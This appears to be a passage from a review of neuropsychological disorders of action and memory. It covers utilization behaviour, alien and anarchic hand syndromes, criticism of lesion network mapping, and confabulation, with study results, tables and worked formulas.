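A single patient cannot show how common the behaviour is. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2011), in *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*, tested 60 patients, 30 with frontal damage, 20 with damage to deeper structures and 10 with damage towards the back of the brain. They used the two existing methods and a third of their own, verbal generation, in which the examiner uncovers objects while the patient is describing an everyday activity. The objects may or may not belong to that activity. Besnard and colleagues reasoned that the description and the sight of the objects would both activate the routine.

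The incidental method produced no cases. The induced method produced three among the 30 frontal patients, and verbal generation produced 12. Positive results on the latter two methods were specific to frontal damage.

Rates are much higher in some studies of behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that shrinks the frontal lobes and changes personality and social behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues reported utilization behaviour in 78 per cent of their patients with this disease, and the incidental form in 66 per cent, but in none of their patients with Alzheimer's disease. However, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues found utilization behaviour in only five of 32 patients with frontotemporal dementia (*Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*).

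| Study | People tested | How the researchers looked for it | Share who used objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besnard and colleagues | 30 with frontal damage | Incidental | 0% |
| Besnard and colleagues | The same 30 | Induced | 10% |
| Besnard and colleagues | The same 30 | Verbal generation | 40% |
| Chapados Noreau | 20 with damage confined to frontal cortex | Objects placed within reach | 5% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Patients with frontotemporal dementia | Personal history and observation | 78% (incidental: 66%) |
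| Flanagan and colleagues | 32 with early frontotemporal dementia | Close to incidental | 16% |

One likely reason for the spread is the extent of the damage. A stroke or an operation may injure one part of the frontal lobe, while frontotemporal dementia also affects the circuits that connect it with deep structures. Chapados Noreau selected patients with damage only to the frontal cortex and the white matter just beneath it. One of the 20 patients poured some water and drank it. But one of 16 patients with temporal damage scribbled on the paper, and one of the 20 healthy volunteers took a tissue from a desk and wiped a laptop screen. Chapados Noreau points out that earlier patients with the sign, including Shallice's, usually had deep damage as well, often to the caudate nucleus. Some had damage only to the thalamus or the caudate, with the frontal lobes intact.

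Her results suggest that damage to the frontal cortex alone rarely causes lasting utilization behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the first weeks after an injury, because she tested the frontal patients an average of nearly eight years after their injuries, and the behaviour had disappeared with time in some of Lhermitte's cases.

The stage of the disease also matters. Flanagan's patients averaged 24 out of 30 on a brief test of general mental ability, and Flanagan and colleagues note that Ghosh's patients were more severely ill. They add that relatives report the behaviour more often than examiners see it. Relatives may have watched a patient for months among familiar things, whereas an examiner has an hour or two and a few objects on a desk. Differences in scoring could widen the gap further. If toying counted as utilization, 40 per cent of Chapados Noreau's healthy volunteers would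 have shown it.

Only comparisons within one group of patients can show how much the method matters, and their results are mixed. In an earlier comparison by Besnard's team, the incidental and induced methods each identified utilization behaviour in three of 20 frontal patients.

The sign also occurs in people with no known brain injury. Lhermitte examined 60 patients on a psychiatric ward and found imitation or utilization behaviour in 18, all of whom had major depression. In another study, boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used objects more often and more quickly than other boys.

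### Competing explanations

Lhermitte thought that the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, prompt a person to reach for and use things. He thought the frontal lobes normally restrain this activity, so frontal damage would release it. He drew on an older theory in which rear systems promote approach and frontal systems promote withdrawal. The neurologist Gary Goldberg later proposed a different balance, between a medial system that starts actions from within and a lateral system that responds to outside cues. Both theories can explain why a patient reaches for a jug, but they less easily explain why a man would refuse a make-up kit, since his choice depended on what the object meant to him.

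On the Norman–Shallice account, the patient has lost the bias that normally holds back schemas for using objects. If so, people with utilization behaviour should do badly on tests that require them to resist a habit, such as the Stroop test. Besnard and colleagues found little support for this. Frontal patients who depended on their surroundings did no worse on executive tests than those who did not, apart from a difference in Stroop completion time. Flanagan and colleagues found no executive score that predicted utilization behaviour, but with only five cases they could have missed a link.

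Lhermitte's patients went on using objects after he had told them not to. The lack of a goal would not explain this, because his instruction gave them one. This limits the reply a defender of the model could make, as with EVR, that the examiner in a Stroop test supplies a goal whereas a jug on a desk does not.

Besnard and colleagues propose a social explanation, in which the patient misjudges what the examiner wants. Jarry and colleagues support this with the case of a patient who was told that a school had 2,537 pupils and 10 supervisors and was asked to work out the head teacher's age. He multiplied and divided, arrived at 63.4, and said he was satisfied. Another task was to order the steps for changing a flat tyre, with "ask for the bill" mixed in. A patient placed it last and explained that he would ask the mechanic who had helped him. No object triggered these answers. The patients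 seemed unable to reject anything the examiner gave them, and they looked for a way to make it reasonable.

If misjudging the examiner is the cause, patients should do badly on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and intend. But J.H., a 50-year-old man who had fallen from a ladder, scored 27 out of 28 on one such test and normally on every executive test. He still showed dependence on his surroundings when Jarry and colleagues tested him with versions of Lhermitte's procedures. They argue that he knew how social situations usually go but could not take a position of his own within one. EVR, similarly, could explain how people ought to behave but did not act on it. Their argument also makes the social explanation harder to refute, because a good theory of mind score no longer counts against it.

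Flanagan and colleagues found some evidence for both the executive and the social explanations, but only for imitation. Scores on card sorting and on understanding other people's intentions and feelings helped predict which patients would imitate the examiner. The card-sorting result is puzzling, because better performance (more categories completed) and worse performance (more perseverative errors) shifted the statistical model's prediction in the same direction. The study also weakens the case for a single syndrome. Thirteen patients imitated and five used objects, but only three did both, and the two scores were almost unrelated.

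Telling the patient to stop is a better test than a questionnaire or a card game. A patient who has merely misread the examiner's wishes should stop when told to, but one who cannot inhibit the action should carry on. Most of Lhermitte's patients carried on. All five of Flanagan's stopped, though one began again after a short interval. The label "utilization behaviour" may therefore cover some people who were trying to be helpful and others who had lost control of their actions.

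### Patient F.K.

Balani, Soto and Humphreys (2011), in *Separating top-down and bottom-up cueing of attention from response inhibition*, looked for the cause of utilization behaviour in one man, F.K. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the inner surface of his frontal lobes and the front of his temporal lobes on both sides. In the experiments, he received a verbal or visual cue, then searched a display for a target. Items associated with the cue strongly affected his search.

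Some cues were colour words printed in a conflicting colour, such as "red" in green. F.K. could not name the print colour, which is the usual Stroop failure, but his attention still went to an item in the display that matched it. He had therefore registered the print colour, even though he could not use it to answer correctly. Balani and colleagues conclude that the control of attention and the inhibition of responses can dissociate.

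Utilization behaviour may involve at least two faults. One is a failure to prioritize the goal of the current task over other information the person has in mind. The other is a failure to hold back a response activated by that irrelevant information. For someone sitting in front of a jug, the first fault would let the thought of pouring displace the examiner's task, and the second would let the person act on it.

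This division may help explain why some patients with utilization behaviour do well on Stroop-type tests. A patient with only the first fault might resist a habit while an examiner kept reminding him of the goal, then drift into using objects once the test was over. Nobody has shown that Besnard's patients were like this. F.K. had both faults, along with damage well beyond the frontal lobes, and had also taken part in a study of people who, like HH, make errors in routine tasks. His case shows that the two faults can be distinguished, but not that either alone would produce the behaviour.

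### "He wanted to do that"

When Lhermitte asked patients why they had used the objects, most gave a plausible reason. One said that Lhermitte had given him the objects, so surely he was meant to use them. A patient who had copied Lhermitte's gestures said it had seemed obvious that he should. Iaccarino and colleagues treat this attitude as part of the diagnosis. The patient notices no conflict between what he did and what he intended, and will say that "he wanted to do that". If he says he did not want to make the movement, they rule out utilization behaviour and consider a disorder in which the patient disowns the hand.

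Monitoring should have detected that the action did not fit the goal. In one account of why it did not, by Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert, the brain controls movement by comparing the state a person wants with the state a movement is likely to produce and the state it does produce. On this account, patients with utilization behaviour do not adequately represent their own goals, so the brain has nothing to compare the action with. It therefore produces no error signal, and the patient becomes aware of the action only after performing it. But most of Lhermitte's patients could repeat his instruction not to use the objects, so they could state the relevant goal and still did not check their actions against it.

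The social explanation does not require this kind of monitoring fault. If a patient lit the candle because he wrongly believed the examiner wanted him to, he did mean to light it, and his report is accurate. A patient's claim that he meant to do it therefore cannot be used to choose between the explanations, since he would say the same under either.

Patients' behaviour during the action is more informative. The patient who dropped some matches put them back in the box before striking one. He noticed the mistake and corrected it, so at least part of his monitoring was working. That monitoring helped him light the candle properly, but it did not detect that nobody had asked him to light it.

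## Alien and anarchic hand: a limb that acts against its owner's intention

An anarchic hand makes purposeful movements that its owner did not intend and may be trying to prevent. People with the condition recognise the hand as their own but disown what it does, whereas patients with utilization behaviour accept their unrequested actions as their own. The broader clinical term "alien limb" also covers limbs that feel foreign or move without clear purpose.

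The overlap between the names goes back to 1972, when Brion and Jedynak described "the sign of the foreign hand". Mark (2025), in *Alien Hand*, explains that they used the term for two different symptoms. Some of their patients did not recognise their own hand when they held it in the other hand, out of sight. Another patient could see his left hand writing gibberish but felt that someone else was writing it. In 1991 Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues proposed "anarchic hand" for patients who cannot control a hand but know it is theirs. Most researchers still write "alien hand" or "alien limb".

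The two problems often occur together. In *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues (2020) questioned 30 patients with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative condition and one of the most common causes of alien limb. Fifteen said that the hand sometimes felt as if it did not belong to them, and 14 said that it floated up on its own. Five said that it tried to stop the good hand, and five that someone else seemed to be controlling it. Nearly all the patients also had apraxia, difficulty carrying out learned movements that weakness or loss of sensation cannot explain. But those with worse apraxia were no more likely to report an alien limb, which suggests that the unwanted movements are not just faulty voluntary movements.

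### Three forms, and a patient who fits none

Clinicians usually distinguish frontal, callosal and posterior forms. In the frontal form, the hand reaches for nearby objects, grips them and does not let go. The damage is usually to the medial frontal cortex on the side of the brain opposite the affected hand. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) includes a 54-year-old woman whose right hand groped continually after a stroke. She could not release its grip and tried to control the hand by clamping it under her thigh.

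The callosal form follows damage to the corpus callosum, and typically one hand interferes with the other. Moghib and colleagues list a 39-year-old man with a haemorrhage that injured his corpus callosum. When he tried to drink, his left hand pushed the cup away. He called the hand "evil" but recognised it as his own.

In the posterior form, the patient has lost much of the feeling in the arm, which may drift upwards or strike the patient. In 1986, Levine and Rinn described a woman who had this form after a stroke towards the back of the brain. Her hand pinched her other arm and knocked off her glasses. She felt as if another being controlled the hand, and she talked to it to try to make it behave.

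Patients do not always fit just one of these categories. The woman who clamped her hand under her thigh had damage to the corpus callosum as well as the frontal lobe. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* (Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2021) describes BG, a 71-year-old woman with damage to the rear of her right hemisphere and none to the frontal cortex. Her left arm floated upwards, as in the posterior form, although she never said that the hand felt foreign. The hand also grasped nearby objects, as in the frontal form, and interfered with her right hand, as in the callosal form.

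Scans showed damage to the long white-matter tracts between the front and rear of BG's brain, and to the rear of the corpus callosum. Pacella and colleagues conclude that anarchic hand is a disconnection syndrome, in which intact regions fail because the connections between them are damaged. They think the distinction between frontal and posterior forms may be an artefact of looking only at the visible injury. A single patient cannot establish this, but BG's case does show that the type of movement is an unreliable guide to which part of the cortex is damaged.

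### Conflict between the hands

In intermanual conflict, one hand obstructs or reverses what the other is doing. One hand dresses the patient while the other undresses them, or one turns a page and the other closes the book. Mark cites a driver whose hands worked against each other on the steering wheel.

The usual explanation of the callosal form is that the injury stops the two hemispheres from coordinating, though each can still perceive, plan and direct movement. If so, the patient still has a supervisor in each hemisphere, but neither can overrule the other. Usually only the left hemisphere can speak, so the patient cannot explain what the right hemisphere is doing. This is also relevant to the false explanations some split-brain patients give.

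Some of the evidence for two supervisors comes from patients with strokes near the corpus callosum who gave conflicting answers to the same question. One patient pointed to the correct face with one hand and a wrong face with the other. Another nodded while denying that he had seen something on his left. These responses are hard to explain as habits triggered by an object.

Conflict over everyday objects has a simpler explanation. The sight of an open cupboard door strongly triggers the action of closing it. If the right hand opens the door and the left hand is no longer under supervision, the left may close it simply because it is open. The left hand would then seem to oppose the patient's plan, even though no competing plan guides it. This also accounts for a man who was shaving with one hand while the other unzipped his jacket, since unzipping a jacket does not interfere with shaving.

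If a second supervisor controls the hand, it should be able to pursue a goal through several steps and find another way when something blocks it. If a routine has merely escaped control, the hand's movements should depend on whatever is within reach. Alien movements are usually short, isolated and simple, which favours the escaped routine in most cases.

Damage to the corpus callosum is also a poor predictor of conflict between the hands. In one study, only 3 per cent of patients with a stroke there developed an alien hand. When Pacella and colleagues compared published cases, intermanual conflict was most frequent after frontal damage and least frequent after callosal damage. Callosal damage was more often linked to a narrower sign, diagonistic dyspraxia, in which a voluntary action by one hand sets off an opposing action by the other. Conflict between the hands is not enough to show that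 a callosal patient has two supervisors, though some may well have them.

### Where the movement comes from

Gary Goldberg's theory of two premotor systems, which researchers have also applied to utilization behaviour, is one account of the frontal form. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020) illustrate it in *Alien limb syndrome* with an apple on a table. When a person sees the apple, the lateral system, centred on the premotor cortex, prepares a reach. The medial system, centred on the supplementary motor area, contributes internal motives such as hunger. Prefrontal regions process the context, including whether the apple belongs to someone else. After damage to the medial system, the lateral system acts without this restraint and the hand takes the apple.

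The site of the damage in many patients supports Goldberg's theory. Wolpe and colleagues had earlier found that alien limb in corticobasal syndrome was more severe in patients with greater changes in the pre-supplementary motor area, just in front of the supplementary motor area, and its connections. But the supplementary motor area is also essential for some sequences of action that the surroundings prompt, so the two systems can't be neatly separated by whether an action's cause is internal or external. The theory also does not easily explain cases where the damage is at the back of the brain.

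A second account starts from affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. Paul Cisek proposed that seeing an object activates several possible actions at once. These actions compete while the brain gathers more information, and prefrontal cortex and deeper structures bias the outcome. His proposal is close to Norman and Shallice's contention scheduling. An alien hand would result if the affordances were too strong or the bias too weak.

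Two experiments support the idea that objects have an unusually strong effect on the hand. In one, described in *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”*, Riddoch and colleagues asked a patient with corticobasal degeneration to pick up a cup with whichever hand was on the same side as the cup. When the cup was on her left with its handle pointing right, she tended to grasp it with her right hand. She did so less often when the cup was upside down with its handle in the same position. The trigger was therefore a cup in its familiar position, not just a handle within reach.

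McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, tested a woman whose right hand was alien. She responded faster with that hand when a picture showed an object suited to it than when the object suited the other hand. They also used masked priming, in which a second image hides a cue before the person can consciously see it. The cue starts to activate a response, which a healthy motor system can then suppress automatically. They found no such suppression in the alien hand.

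This second result complicates the idea of a lost supervisor. Nobody can deliberately resist a cue they have not seen, so the missing inhibition was not supervision in Norman and Shallice's sense. The fault may lie partly in the automatic competition, which would then produce a response too strong for a healthy supervisor to hold back. But the experiment involved one patient with a degenerative disease, so it cannot show which damaged area was responsible.

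Affordances cannot explain every alien movement. Some patients' hands slap or choke them while they sleep, and an arm that floats upwards is not reaching for anything. A strong affordance also does not explain why the patient disowns the movement, since healthy people who absent-mindedly pick up a pen do not feel that someone else moved their hand.

### Why the movement feels foreign

The comparator model, which Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert also applied to utilization behaviour, is an attempt to explain this feeling. The brain works out a motor command that should bring the body into the state the person wants, and sends it to the muscles. It also uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict what the movement will feel like. If the prediction matches the sensations that follow, the person feels that they made the movement. If someone else lifts the person's arm, there is no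 command and therefore no matching prediction, so the movement feels as if it came from outside.

Researchers have placed the fault in alien limb at different points in this process. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith suggested that the motor commands have become detached from what the patient wants. Biran and colleagues proposed that an alien movement has no desired state or prediction behind it, because the predicting system is disconnected from sensory feedback. The patient still sees and feels the hand move, but has nothing to compare the movement with.

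A movement can fail to match a person's goal and still feel like their own. The man who went to fetch his car and dressed for gardening did not think that someone else had dressed him. His action presumably still matched the prediction from his own motor commands.

Wolpe and colleagues object that a simple comparator does not fit what healthy people report either. People sometimes accept an action as their own even when the result differs from the prediction. They also sometimes claim an action merely because the outcome fits what they intended, so the sense of having acted must depend partly on judgements made afterwards. Some theorists have added further comparisons to the model to account for these reports. The model also explains more about why a movement feels foreign than about why the hand made it.

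Wolpe and colleagues try to explain both with a single theory. On their account, the brain moves the body by predicting sensations. It predicts the feeling of a raised spoon, for example, and the motor system moves the arm until the sensations match. Several predictions may conflict, and the brain gives more weight to those with higher precision, meaning less uncertainty. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of variance. If two predictions have values *m*₁ and *m*₂ and precisions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the best combination is:

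combined prediction = (*p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Suppose that 0 means leaving the apple alone and 1 means taking it, and that the precisions are the following invented numbers. The person knows that the apple belongs to someone else, which predicts 0 with a precision of 8. The sight of the apple predicts 1 with a precision of 2. The average of the two predictions, weighted by precision, is 0.2, so the hand stays roughly where it is. If brain damage raises the precision of the second prediction to 32, the average becomes 0.8 and the hand reaches for the apple. The person still knows that the apple belongs to someone else, but the weight on that knowledge has fallen from 80% to 20%.

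Wolpe and colleagues propose that medial frontal regions normally set the precision of predictions in lateral regions. When damage interrupts this influence, the leading affordance keeps too much precision and produces a movement. The movement feels alien because it conflicts with the patient's intact higher-level beliefs. Frontotemporal dementia damages the higher levels themselves. Patients grasp and use objects but do not find these actions alien, because little remains for the actions to conflict with.

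This is the only one of the four accounts that explains why similar actions feel alien to some patients and not to others. But its flexibility is a weakness. Wolpe and colleagues say that damage to either medial or lateral regions can raise precision, the first by removing a restraint and the second directly. Other researchers have used overly precise predictions to explain the tics of Tourette syndrome and some psychogenic movement disorders, so high precision alone does not predict an alien limb.

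One testable prediction of the theory is that damage further forward in the brain should produce longer and more complex alien movements. BG is an awkward case, because her hand grasped objects and interfered with her other hand although all the direct damage to her cortex was further back. A defender of the theory could point to her damaged connections with the frontal lobes, but would then need to specify which connections count.

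### Willed and unwilled movements of the same hand

Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, compared the two kinds of movement in WH, a 75-year-old man with possible corticobasal degeneration. His left hand would not let go of the ball when he tried to serve in table tennis. It also grabbed his face and gripped harder when he tried to pull it away with his right hand. At night he covered the arm and left the bedside lamp on.

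Spontaneous attacks are hard to study in a scanner, but WH's left hand also pushed back whenever someone gently pushed it. An experimenter pushed the hand every two seconds in 16-second blocks, and did the same to the right hand, which did not respond. In a second experiment, WH deliberately bent and straightened each hand in turn. He could move the alien hand on request, but said it took great concentration.

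Willed and unwilled movements of the left hand both came with activity in the primary motor cortex, the cerebellum and the precuneus, a region on the inner surface towards the back of the brain. Only the unwilled movements came with activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, which other studies had linked to stopping a response. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that WH was trying to stop the hand. They attribute the precuneus activity to a conflict over who was moving the hand, since it was absent when he moved his healthy hand.

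If they are right, the attempt at control was under way but failed. But the evidence is thin. They compared pushing the alien hand with pushing the healthy one, and deliberate movement with rest, but never directly compared willed and unwilled movements. The tasks also differed, since WH had nothing to do in the first experiment and had to follow instructions in the second. And pushing back against a touch is much simpler than seizing one's own face.

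### Mapping unwilled action and the loss of will

Akinetic mutism is close to the opposite of an alien limb. The patient can move and speak but hardly does either, apparently for lack of motivation. Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (*Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, 2018) looked for a brain network behind each condition, using 50 published cases of alien limb and 28 of akinetic mutism or its milder form, abulia, all caused by strokes.

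The injuries in the alien limb cases were scattered, with 36 per cent involving the parietal lobes, 24 per cent the medial frontal cortex and 22 per cent the corpus callosum. Darby and colleagues used lesion network mapping to look for something the injuries had in common. They traced each injury onto a standard brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the same site. They then overlaid the maps to see which regions appeared in most of them.

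All 28 injuries that caused akinetic mutism or abulia were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Forty-five of the 50 injuries that caused alien limb were connected to the precuneus. Darby and colleagues concluded that the wish to act and the sense of being responsible for an action depend on separate networks.

Darby and colleagues also compared these cases with patients who had similar physical symptoms. People with hemiparesis cannot move one side of the body properly but still want to. People with hemichorea make involuntary movements but, according to Darby and colleagues, still feel responsible for them. The link to the anterior cingulate was stronger in akinetic mutism than in hemiparesis, and the link to the precuneus was stronger in alien limb than in hemichorea. Darby and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the second comparison.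 A patient who disowns an involuntary movement is arguably right, so the patients with hemichorea may be the ones with a disturbed sense of responsibility.

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a more basic criticism, of lesion network mapping itself. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), many of the more than 200 studies the team examined show almost identical networks for unrelated disorders. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that van den Heuvel kept finding the same map for psychosis, migraine, insomnia and vertigo. Injuries his team placed at random also produced essentially the same map.

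The problem comes from using one set of healthy connections for every patient. These connections form a table in which each row lists how strongly one brain region is connected to all the others. Each injury selects a few rows, and the method combines the rows from all the patients. As scattered injuries accumulate, the result approaches the average of the whole table, which is the same for every disorder. Regions with many strong connections will then stand out whatever disorder the patients have.

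Defenders of the method reply that they already knew about this and correct for it. Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, says that a well-chosen comparison group has the same general pattern, so a difference between groups can still be informative. Shan Siddiqi says in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) that van den Heuvel's team did not run such tests. Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who also co-wrote the alien limb study, reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps are specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel answers that extra tests cannot fix a method that draws every network from the same source. František Váša, a neuroscientist who does not use the method, takes a position between the two.

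Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial fix in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of injuries to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping the injuries' size and shape, and tested whether the real map showed more overlap than the random ones. The maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed this test, but no part of the migraine map did. Only some published maps therefore seem to be genuine. The data included 48 alien limb cases, but the paper reported no separate result for them.

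Of Darby and colleagues' two findings, the alien limb result is more credible, though it still needs a test like Cui's. Darby and colleagues placed akinetic mutism in the anterior cingulate, which is part of the map that van den Heuvel kept finding. Van den Heuvel did not list the precuneus, where they placed alien limb, and they say the spot they identified there has relatively few connections to the rest of the brain. They also used comparison groups, as defenders of the method recommend.

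### Noticing without being able to stop

In the frontal form, according to *When the diagnosis is in the patient's hand*, patients are aware of the intrusive movements but cannot suppress them at will, so they restrain the hand by sitting on it, putting it in a pocket or holding it with the other one. To do this, a patient has to remember what they wanted, notice that the hand is doing something else, choose a remedy and carry it out. The patient can still monitor their actions and has lost control of only one limb, so they cannot have lost a single supervisor that directs all behaviour.

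Patients with utilization behaviour, by contrast, claim the action as their own, so they see nothing to stop. This difference is partly a matter of definition, since clinicians use the patient's account to tell the two disorders apart. The disorders also tend to occur in different diseases, which is better evidence that they differ. Alien limb is common in corticobasal syndrome, but Wolpe and colleagues report that it is not associated with the frontal degeneration of frontotemporal dementia.

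Some patients with an alien limb do not notice its movements until somebody points them out. Moghib and colleagues list a 61-year-old woman who had had a stroke. Her right arm floated upwards and her right hand stroked the bed. She did not recognise the arm as hers, seemed unaware that anything was wrong and did not try to stop it.

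## Confabulation: false memories and false reasons given in good faith

To confabulate is to make a false statement about one's memory, situation or reasons without meaning to deceive. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who became a patient at Schnider's clinic in Geneva after an artery burst in her brain. She was convinced that she worked there and kept walking out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

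Someone who confabulates feels sure of being right and resists correction, as the treatment trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* points out, whereas liars know the truth and people who guess know that they are guessing. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from delusion, a false belief that a person holds firmly against the evidence, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced one's wife. The psychiatrist's belief was just as firm and false, and *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* notes that some theorists treat the two conditions as closely related. In practice, clinicians mostly speak of confabulation when the person has a memory disorder and the false statement concerns their own past or plans.

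A listener often cannot tell that someone is confabulating. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, describe MG, a patient who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A listener can also mistake deliberate invention for confabulation. Phineas Gage's mother said that he entertained his young nephews and nieces with extraordinary adventures that had never happened. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, suggest that he may have been confabulating, but he may also have been knowingly making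 up stories to amuse the children.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement that a confabulation be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same faulty process can produce a true statement by luck. For example, a patient who always says he had dinner at home last night will be right whenever he did.

### Four forms

Schnider distinguishes four forms of memory confabulation. An intrusion is a wrong item in a memory test, such as a word not on the list. A momentary confabulation is a false answer or remark in conversation. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients also act on their false memories and are disoriented about the date, the place or why they are there. Fantastic confabulations are stories that nobody could believe.

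In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) looked for all four forms in 29 people with severe amnesia. Ten acted on their false memories. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave for work, one tried to get to the airport, and one prepared for dinner guests who were not coming. Another believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who regularly visited him. Only one patient, a 34-year-old man whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest, produced fantastic confabulations. He said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter and wanted to kill him because he was a spy.

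Patients with the severe forms did not always show the mild ones, as they should if the forms were degrees of one disorder. One man added 20 wrong words (intrusions) in the word-list test but never acted on a false memory, while another acted on his false memories and added no wrong words. A third acted on his but gave only one false answer on a questionnaire about his life and surroundings. Intrusions, at least, seem to have a separate cause.

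### Search and check

Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice extended the idea of a supervisory system to memory in their 1996 paper *Confabulation and the control of recollection*. They drew on recordings of healthy people thinking aloud as they tried to recall everyday events. The speakers made false starts and errors, which they often caught and corrected.

On their account, recall begins with a description of what is wanted. Someone asked about last Christmas might look for a Christmas within the past year at which they were present. Memory returns a candidate, perhaps a dinner at their sister's house. A check then compares the candidate with the description and with other things the person knows. If the sister moved abroad three years ago, the dinner must belong to an earlier year, so the person rejects it and searches again. General reasoning helps settle conflicts and judge what is plausible.

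Damage at different points should produce different errors. If the description is too vague, the patient may recall a typical Christmas and report a habit as if it were an event. A poor description can also retrieve nothing. This may have happened to RJ, who could name only one animal until Baddeley and Wilson gave him a precise clue. If the description and the check are sound but memory holds no record of the day, the patient should say "I don't know", as many people with amnesia do. If the check fails, the patient accepts the dinner at the sister's house and may contradict himself a minute later. If general reasoning fails too, he may report something as implausible as a helicopter full of soldiers.

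The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch, who called confabulation "honest lying", proposed a similar division. Some memories come to mind automatically in response to a cue, while others require a deliberate search and a judgement about the result. When brain damage disrupts the deliberate part, the patient accepts whatever comes to mind first. Moscovitch's patient HW said he had been married for about four months, when it had been more than 30 years. He also said he had four children, the eldest of them 32. When Moscovitch asked how that was possible, HW said they were adopted, and he agreed that it all sounded a little strange. HW could evidently see the contradiction once Moscovitch pointed it out, but he kept the false memory and invented a new fact to explain it. His trouble therefore lay at least partly in how he responded to the error after detecting it.

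Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and their colleagues tested the account in 2006 by asking patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Those who confabulated included more wrong details than other patients. This is hard to explain if patients merely confuse one time in their lives with another, because the events in these stories don't belong to any time in their lives.

Other results fit less well with the idea that patients accept whatever comes to mind, which implies that they should be easy to mislead. Healthy people who have studied words such as "hill", "valley" and "range" often claim to have seen "mountain" as well. McCormick and colleagues report that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region most often linked with confabulation, make this mistake less often. Yet those who confabulate will accept highly implausible statements about events in their own lives.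 Their checking may therefore be worse for personal memories than for word lists. Or "mountain" may never come to mind, because they make less use of the general knowledge that suggests it to everyone else.

Dalla Barba and La Corte object to all theories of this kind because, in their view, a frontal lobe that inspects memories and passes only the true ones to consciousness is a homunculus. Burgess and Shallice partly answer this objection by dividing the job into steps that can fail separately. They leave open how the check can distinguish a true memory from a false one when the person has nothing else to compare it with.

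### Schnider's early filter

Schnider thinks the fault in patients who act on their false memories comes earlier. He argues that the orbitofrontal cortex registers whether a memory refers to the present before the person has fully recognised it. Most thoughts and memories don't refer to the present, and a signal from this region marks them as such. Without that signal, a memory of seeing patients feels like a reason to go and see them now.

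His group tests this with a picture task. In the first run, the patient sees a long series of drawings, some of which appear twice, and must say which ones are repeats. This requires only a sense of familiarity. Between 45 and 60 minutes later, the patient sees the same drawings in a different order and must again pick out repeats within the current run. Now every drawing is familiar, so the patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from this run or the last one. Healthy people find this easy. The score, called temporal context confusion, or TCC, measures how much the false alarms increase:

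TCC = (false alarms in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

A hit is one of the 40 repeats that the patient correctly identifies. A false alarm is a "yes" to one of the 80 first appearances. A patient with 36 hits and 2 false alarms in the first run, then 32 hits and 18 false alarms in the second, would score 18/32 − 2/36, or about 0.51. In earlier studies, healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3, and patients who acted on false memories scored 0.3 or more.

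Nahum and colleagues added a second task, based on the idea that these patients do not learn when an expected event fails to happen. The psychiatrist, for example, kept looking for her patients even though she never found them waiting. In the task, a patient sees two faces and predicts which one will have a black disk on its nose. The disk stays with the same face for several trials and then fails to appear, which means it has moved to the other face and the patient should switch.

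| Measure | Ten patients who acted on false memories | Other amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal context confusion | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Failures to switch after the disk did not appear | 74% | 24% |
| Orientation questions answered correctly, out of 20 | 9.3 | 16.6 |

Failures to switch, combined with delayed recall of a word list, correctly classified all ten patients who acted on false memories and 89 per cent of the others. These figures probably overstate the tests' accuracy, because Nahum and colleagues picked the two best predictors from a long list and tested them on the same patients. The difference in orientation is expected, since disorientation is part of the definition of this form. The large differences on the two filter tasks are better evidence, because those tasks were not part of the definition.

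Several other findings support the theory. The patients' injuries overlap most in the rear of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and the same area becomes active when healthy people do the second run. Monkeys with damage there have trouble giving up a choice that no longer brings a reward. In one study, patients' false alarms fell as their sense of reality returned. Electrical recordings show that the healthy brain responds differently to first appearances in the second run after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the signs of recognition at 400 to 600 milliseconds.

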